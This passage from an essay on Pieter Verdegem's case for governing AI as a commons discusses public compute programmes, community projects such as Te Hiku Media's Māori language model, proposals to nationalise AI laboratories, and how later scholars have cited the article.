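The programme also relies partly on donations from companies that it could make researchers less dependent on. Fourteen other federal agencies and 28 private partners joined the pilot, and the private partners give computing, models and other resources in kind. Kelley (2026), in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*, names Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among them.

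Europe's EuroHPC, which pools public supercomputers across countries, is the clearest case of nested organisation, with national centres working under a European body. But its users don't govern it either.

#### How large is public compute?

Public compute is also small. The NAIRR operations centre will receive $35 million over five years, roughly what Anthropic spent on infrastructure every eight hours between July and September 2026. The comparison is imperfect because NSF does not allow the centre to buy the machines researchers use. But NSF's regional AI infrastructure programme, which will start with ten hubs, is worth only $100 million, according to *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure* (Bennet, 2026).

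European governments have more ambitious plans. JUPITER, a EuroHPC machine, is among the ten most powerful supercomputers in the TOP500 ranking, and a second machine of its class should arrive in 2027, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). The ranking omits many commercial AI clusters because their owners don't enter them.

In July 2026 the EU also invited bids to build up to seven AI "gigafactories". It hopes for more than €10 billion of public money and €20 billion from private investors, according to Telecompaper's *EU opens tender for EUR 10 bln in funding for AI gigafactories*. Firm commitments came to only about €1 billion, and the chips will still be American, as Stan (2026) reports in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*. Even the full €30 billion would be around a twentieth of what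 Epoch AI expected the largest cloud companies to invest in 2026. If private investors provide two-thirds of the money, they will presumably want a say in who uses the machines.

#### A model for the Māori language

Te Hiku Media, a non-profit Māori media organisation in the remote New Zealand town of Kaitaia, comes much closer to Ostrom's idea of a commons. It built an AI model to help revive te reo, the Māori language. With the community's consent, it collected 310 hours of speech from 2,500 people in ten days. It bought its chips at half price, trained the model locally with open-source tools, and wrote a licence to stop others from using the data against the community. In *AI as commons*, Kostakis and Tympas (2025) present the project as proof that community-controlled AI is already viable.

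The project does well on boundaries and contributions, since the people who gave their voices belong to the community the model serves. Collective choice is harder to judge, because Kostakis and Tympas report that contributors consented to being recorded and that there is a licence, but they don't report a vote on how the recordings are later used. Garrido-Merchán considers sanctions a weak point across the field, because most AI commons can only exclude people who break the rules. A licence adds the threat of legal action, but a small non-profit may struggle to afford a case against a large company.

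Te Hiku Media also chose a task that suited its size. Kostakis and Tympas argue that small, specialised models can match much larger ones, which is plausible for a language that big companies have little reason to serve well. The argument doesn't apply to a general model that writes software and helps with research, where being first still takes enormous amounts of compute. Not every community could count on half-price chips, either.

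The BigScience project shows that public compute and shared governance can work together. It was an open collaboration of researchers who trained BLOOM, a 176-billion-parameter language model, on a public supercomputer and released it in 2022. Garrido-Merchán considers such combinations the most durable, because a group that shares only its data, or only its computers, can lose control at any stage it doesn't share. But the strongest open models now come from companies rather than public collaborations.

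There are many smaller efforts. In *AI Commons*, Varon, Costanza-Chock and colleagues identified 234 organisations, cooperatives, companies and projects in Africa, the Americas and Europe for a survey by the Brazilian organisation Coding Rights. They call these "potential seeds" of an AI commons, so the number measures interest rather than working alternatives.

### Can companies simply absorb it?

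Free software is both the best precedent for an AI commons and the clearest warning to its supporters. Volunteers built much of the internet's infrastructure in the hope of spreading power more evenly. Instead, as Kostakis and Tympas point out, Linux came to run the systems of the largest technology companies, and many contributors made no money from it directly. In *The Decline of the Digital Commons*, Stalder (2026) argues that by the 2010s digital capitalism had absorbed the digital commons, though not completely, and that commercial AI now threatens many of the everyday practices that survived.

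Companies can also absorb shared work by training AI on it, and then compete with it. If people ask a chatbot instead of visiting the forum it learned from, the forum may lose its visitors and then its contributors. Chan and colleagues warned of this in 2023. If they are right, a company can damage an information commons without removing anything from it.

The advocacy group Open Future accepts much of the criticism. Its *AI and the Commons* (2024) describes a "paradox of open", in which openness can challenge concentrated power but can also help build it. The group would keep openness and add public computing and trusted shared data sets, so that people outside the large companies could use what is open. Kostakis and Tympas add that governments should buy from projects that communities really control, and should pay for the upkeep of tools as well as for research.

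These measures would help, but there would have to be a lot of public computing, because a company with a thousand times the chips will still get more out of the same open data set. Licences that require something in return, such as sharing improvements, deal with the imbalance more directly, but they are harder to enforce when nobody outside a company can see what it trained its models on.

### Rationing compute

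Two people can use the same data set at once without limiting each other, but they have to divide a chip's capacity. Lovén (2026), in *Institutions for the Post-Scarcity of Judgment*, describes AI infrastructure as "rival in production, non-rival in inference", which means that people compete for the compute to train a model but not for use of the finished model. The second claim is only partly true. Anyone can copy the model's parameters, but every answer takes up time on a chip, so users of a popular public service would soon have to wait.

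Demand for computing power already exceeds what governments provide. In the United States, the number of researchers who need advanced computing and the price of the hardware are both rising faster than public investment, according to the National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge*.

Scarcity does not rule out a commons, since many of the communities Ostrom studied existed to share out scarce irrigation water. But it makes the rules for allocating computing time central, and Verdegem leaves them out. As Lovén observes, a public computing cooperative would still have gatekeepers, but they would be whoever writes the rules rather than investors. Garrido-Merchán suggests an elected allocation board or a council of the institutions that use the machines. Either would give users real power, but large universities could easily dominate both, and a board of researchers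 might be reluctant to give a community radio station a few weeks of computing time.

### Dangerous capabilities

Verdegem treats wider access to AI as good and doesn't discuss the risk that a model could help people do serious harm. That omission was easier to understand in early 2022 than it would be now. A year after his paper, Chan and colleagues, who share his aim of democratising AI, warned that unrestricted access could weaken democratic control by preventing a society from limiting uses it has decided against.

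Garrido-Merchán cites a 2024 paper by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues, who found little evidence that open models added much to the best-known risks of misuse. That was a reasonable reply at the time, but models have since become far more capable, so it can't settle the question today.

A commons need not be open to everyone. The fisheries Ostrom studied had members and limits, and Te Hiku Media restricts the use of its recordings. A public institution could keep a dangerous model on its own machines and offer supervised access, but users would have to trust the operator, much as they trust a company now. If it published the parameters instead, users would no longer depend on the operator, but nobody could withdraw the model. A community would have to accept one of these risks, though it could vote on which.

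### Public ownership of the laboratories

O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, also want to govern AI as a commons, but they would turn the companies that build the leading models into non-profit organisations under collective ownership. They see a strong case for nationalising AI development too, or for creating an international institution modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. They think worker cooperatives wouldn't be enough, because AI affects all of humanity and not only the people who make it.

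This plan offers a clearer way to overcome the incumbents than Verdegem's, because the public would take over existing staff, models and compute contracts instead of building a smaller rival from nothing. It also makes dangerous capabilities easier to contain, if the new owner is careful. But OpenAI alone would cost more than a trillion dollars, and a government that paid less could expect years in court. Most countries don't have a leading laboratory to nationalise, so they would depend on an international agreement that the United States and China might have little reason to sign.

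Changing who owns an AI laboratory also does not guarantee that its purpose will change. OpenAI began as a non-profit and still took on commercial investors. A nationalised laboratory might not need such investors, but it would give one country's current and future governments control of an unusually powerful technology. An international body would divide that control among several states and still leave ordinary users with as little say in decisions as NAIRR's users have. O'Neill and colleagues recommend citizens' assemblies to bring the public into AI policy, but an assembly would have real power over a laboratory only if the laboratory's owners had to follow the assembly's decisions.

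## How has the article been received?

By May 2026, four years after the article appeared, Crossref had counted 73 works that cite it. Crossref registers scholarly publications and matches up the reference lists that publishers send it. The P2P Foundation's wiki, run by supporters of the commons, includes the article in an entry titled *Political Economy of AI Capitalism*, and the Social Science Research Council in the United States lists it on its MediaWell site. Both pages reprint Verdegem's abstract without comment, which suggests that someone thought the article relevant but doesn't show whether they agreed with it.

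A citation doesn't necessarily mean agreement, since scholars cite works they build on, works they dispute and works they mention only to show that a debate exists. The researchers below come from machine learning, data policy, sociology and media research. Some use Verdegem's account of how a few firms came to dominate AI, and others are more interested in common or public ownership.

### Agreeing about Big Tech

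Hernandez-Garcia, Volokhova and colleagues (2025) wrote *Irresponsible AI* for fellow machine-learning researchers, who they think pay too little attention to corporate influence on their field. They cite Verdegem for the claims that Big Tech contributes to AI's harms, that technical fixes alone won't prevent those harms, that companies push for general-purpose systems, and that the need to grow drives companies' decisions.

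Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues' point about general-purpose systems seems to stretch the article. They object to single systems meant to do almost anything and would prefer small tools designed with the communities that need them. Verdegem, however, calls AI a general-purpose technology because many industries use it, which would be true even if every industry had its own narrow model.

They also gather better evidence about talent than the acquisition counts in Verdegem's article. Papers with Big Tech authors made up 13% of those at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2008–09 and 47% ten years later. In the United States and Canada, the share of new PhDs in AI-related fields who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to 70% in 2020. "Industry" includes start-ups, so the PhD figures are evidence that universities are losing people, but not that a handful of companies are hiring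 them.

Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues suggest that researchers refuse Big Tech's money, join unions, blow the whistle and help found worker-owned start-ups. They do not discuss the commons, but the start-ups resemble the cooperatives Verdegem recommends. The rest of the plan depends on researchers withholding their labour, which could put pressure on companies short of specialists but would not provide data centres for anyone else.

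The article also appears among the references of *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025), another work on corporate influence over research.

Vincent and colleagues cite Verdegem once, alongside research on AI safety, as an example of work on the concentration of power. They share his concern about this but doubt his kind of remedy. They think regulation, including public ownership, can't solve the whole problem, because AI companies have too much political influence and governments would struggle to act together. They want journalists, researchers, artists and other producers of information to bargain collectively with AI companies over how the companies use their work and how much they pay for it.

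Vincent and colleagues would have trusted representatives hold information for large groups of people and release it on agreed terms, because they expect the largest firms to gain the most if it is simply made public. This is close to the data trust Verdegem recommends, so they disagree with him less on that point than it first appears. Their objection to making information public applies more strongly to his definition of a commons as something open to all members of society.

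If a large group of publishers or artists bargains collectively, competition authorities might treat it as a cartel, even though the companies it bargains with are far more powerful. Vincent and colleagues therefore ask regulators to state clearly that such groups are lawful, since producers may be afraid to organise without that assurance.

### Taking up common and public ownership

Aykutalp and Çelik (2026), of Kafkas University in Turkey, come closest to adopting Verdegem's proposal. *Artificial intelligence as the common* cites him for the idea that AI has the characteristics of a commons and so needs new approaches to property and governance. Their bibliography omits his article, so counts based on reference lists would miss this citation.

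Aykutalp and Çelik also go further than Verdegem. He proposes that society organise AI as a commons, whereas they argue that AI already is one by nature, because it consists of language, research and data that millions of people produced together. In their view, companies have enclosed this commons behind closed models and paid subscriptions, and people should govern it in common as well.

That conclusion doesn't follow from AI's collective origin alone. A dictionary also consists of words that nobody in particular invented, but few people think this makes the publisher's edition common property. AI's collective origin is a good reason to ask what companies owe the public, but it doesn't settle whether they owe a share of ownership, a tax, a licence fee or free access.

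Aykutalp and Çelik consider the main economic objection, that nobody would spend billions of dollars on data centres without secure property rights. They reply that public funding and open research produced much of the underlying knowledge. They add that too many overlapping rights can block innovation, because a project may never start if dozens of owners can each veto it. The legal scholar Michael Heller called this problem the "anticommons". This is a reasonable case against excessive patenting, but it leaves open who would pay for the data centres.

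Rahman gives a more definite answer in *Is Another AI Possible?*, a 2025 report for a media research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. Taxes on large technology companies, public subsidies and money from Congress would go into a trust fund for public AI. Federal and state regulators would oversee it and consult local boards of experts, civil-society groups and people the systems affect. The boards would require audits of the algorithms and public documentation of models used in critical services. Rahman adapts much of this from the media scholar Victor Pickard's plan for public media centres.

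Rahman's reference list includes the 2022 article, but the discussion of Verdegem's ideas draws mainly on a handbook chapter Verdegem published in 2023. The listing therefore overstates the article's influence, while the missing entry in Aykutalp and Çelik's bibliography understates it.

Rahman also hopes to see AI treated as a public utility, but acknowledges that a new government could dismantle the scheme and that even nationalising Amazon or regulating OpenAI as a utility would not meet the needs of the whole world. Most existing alternatives are small and concentrated in richer countries.

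One of Rahman's examples shows how hard it is to become independent of Big Tech. Researchers at Stanford and the University of Washington built a reasoning model called s1 for about $50 in cloud computing credits. They started from a free model made by Alibaba, trained it to imitate the reasoning of a Google model, and rented the chips. It cost so little only because two large companies had already done the expensive work. Rahman concludes that alternatives can develop gradually but can't yet separate from the industry.

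These authors seem to have taken up Verdegem's account of concentration more readily than his term "AI capitalism", which none of them builds an argument around. Aykutalp and Çelik prefer "cognitive capitalism", an older term for an economy in which knowledge is the main source of wealth. Vincent and colleagues warn of a "capital singularity", in which money, information and market power are concentrated in very few hands. Rahman writes of "industrial AI".

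None of these authors criticises the article directly. No published rebuttal has come to light, so there is no reply from Verdegem to report. The lack of criticism is only weak evidence for the article's argument, because most of these authors already distrusted Big Tech and usually cited the article in just one sentence. An economist who believes that large firms make AI cheaper and better would test the argument much harder.

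### A separate strand of AI research

Verdegem's article belongs to a fairly small part of critical research on AI. In *Tracing Class and Capitalism in Critical AI Research*, Ericson, Dobbe and Lindgren set out to measure how much scholars in that field discuss capitalism and class. In June 2023 they searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, for works that combined AI, machine learning or data science with terms such as "Marx", "capitalism", "feminism", "racism" or "social justice". They also searched for the phrase "critical AI studies".

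The search returned 1,212 works. One of the three authors checked the titles, abstracts and keywords in random order and removed works that only used AI as a tool, mentioned it in passing or treated it as purely technical. The team also excluded texts they couldn't obtain and a few in other languages, leaving 300 articles with about 2.6 million words.

They then used software that represents each article as a list of 300 numbers, so that articles with similar vocabulary have similar lists. They sorted the articles into six groups. Two of the groups, containing 95 articles in total, dealt mainly with subjects like labour, capital, power and surveillance. The table shows how many times some words appeared in an average article.

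| Word or part of a word | In the 95 articles | In the other articles |
|---|---|---|
| capital | 22.91 | 6.28 |
| Marx | 5.73 | 1.89 |
| coloni- | 8.25 | 2.52 |
| gender | 5.60 | 12.69 |
| bias | 3.14 | 14.26 |
| fairness | 1.19 | 6.01 |

Ericson and colleagues acknowledge that some of this contrast is unavoidable, because the software grouped the articles by their words. The size of the gaps is still informative. Scholars who write about capitalism rarely use the language of bias and fairness, perhaps because it suggests a fault that engineers could repair. They write about colonialism more often than the others, so they don't confine themselves to economic class. But ideas about gender, and to some extent race, have spread through the whole field, while Marxist ideas have mostly stayed in one part of it.

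The researchers built the sample by searching for words like "capitalism", so it can't show how common such work is overall. In a separate search of the social sciences, arts and humanities, they found that 330 of 49,254 works on AI, or about 0.7%, mentioned Marx or capitalism in the title, abstract or keywords. This figure is rough because both totals include works that use AI to study something else, and a scholar can write about monopoly or ownership without using either word. It also predates most of the research that followed ChatGPT.

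Ericson and colleagues think the separation harms both sides. Researchers who add a little critical theory to a technical project may lose sight of the power behind the technology. Those who apply Marxism to AI may develop concepts at length without enough evidence or attention to practical use. The second warning is about a type of paper, and both of their examples are by other writers. They don't cite Verdegem, and they didn't publish their list of articles, so it isn't clear whether his is among the 95.

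They want analysis of class and capitalism to become part of mainstream AI research, alongside work on gender, race and colonialism. Verdegem has since moved in a similar direction.

### Verdegem's work since 2022

Verdegem's 2023 chapter, "Critical AI Studies Meets Critical Political Economy", appeared in a handbook edited by Simon Lindgren, who co-wrote the study of 300 articles. According to Rahman, Verdegem again examines who owns the cloud services, supercomputers and data sets behind AI, and again proposes treating AI as a public utility. He also calls AI an ideology that serves the powerful but is presented as benefiting everyone, and argues that the hype hides exploited labour, environmental damage and growing inequality.

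In 2024 Verdegem and Andrea Medrado published work in English and Portuguese that applied participatory action research to AI. In this method, the people who live with a problem help researchers study it and try to change it. Verdegem and Medrado call their version a "South-North approach". Rahman cites them on the movement for "decolonial AI", whose supporters want Indigenous peoples and communities in the Global South to develop technology on their own terms. In 2022 Verdegem had mainly asked who should own AI. A participatory approach also raises the question of who decides what the problem is, which matters for a commons because its members may want different things from it.

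Xiao and Verdegem (2025), in *Hype, Resistance, Power and Inequalities*, make the change of approach explicit. They warn that critical political economy, used alone, can lead to "economic reductionism", or explaining everything by who owns what. They combine it with cultural studies, which examines how people understand technology, form identities around it and resist it. Cultural studies has the opposite weakness, because scholars who focus on people's freedom to resist may overlook how little choice they have.

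Their framework has five parts:

- who owns and controls AI
- how power works through inequalities other than class, and how these overlap
- how people talk about AI, including the hype
- how people use and experience AI in everyday life, which researchers would study through ethnography, or close observation
- how communities resist AI and create alternatives

Xiao and Verdegem mostly supplement the 2022 argument. They still write of "AI capitalism", hold that Big Tech controls the larger structures, and put ownership first. They describe reductionism as a risk of the approach and don't say that the earlier article fell into it. CAMRI, Verdegem's research institute at Westminster, likewise says in a notice, *Pieter Verdegem publishes new article on critical AI research in Sociology Compass* (2026), that the new work "builds on" his earlier writing.

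However, the new framework revises Verdegem's 2022 decision to concentrate on infrastructure, which he made partly because a broader study might lose sight of how few companies were in charge. He and Xiao now also treat too narrow a focus as a danger. Common ownership alone doesn't make a system fair, so the members of a commons would need ways to challenge each other as well as the companies.

CAMRI also reports that Verdegem holds a British Academy fellowship with Ofcom, the UK communications regulator, to study how AI affects trust in the media. Ofcom oversees post, broadcasting and telecommunications, three of the services whose regulation he proposed in 2022 as a model for AI. His fellowship project is about trust, not who should own the technology.
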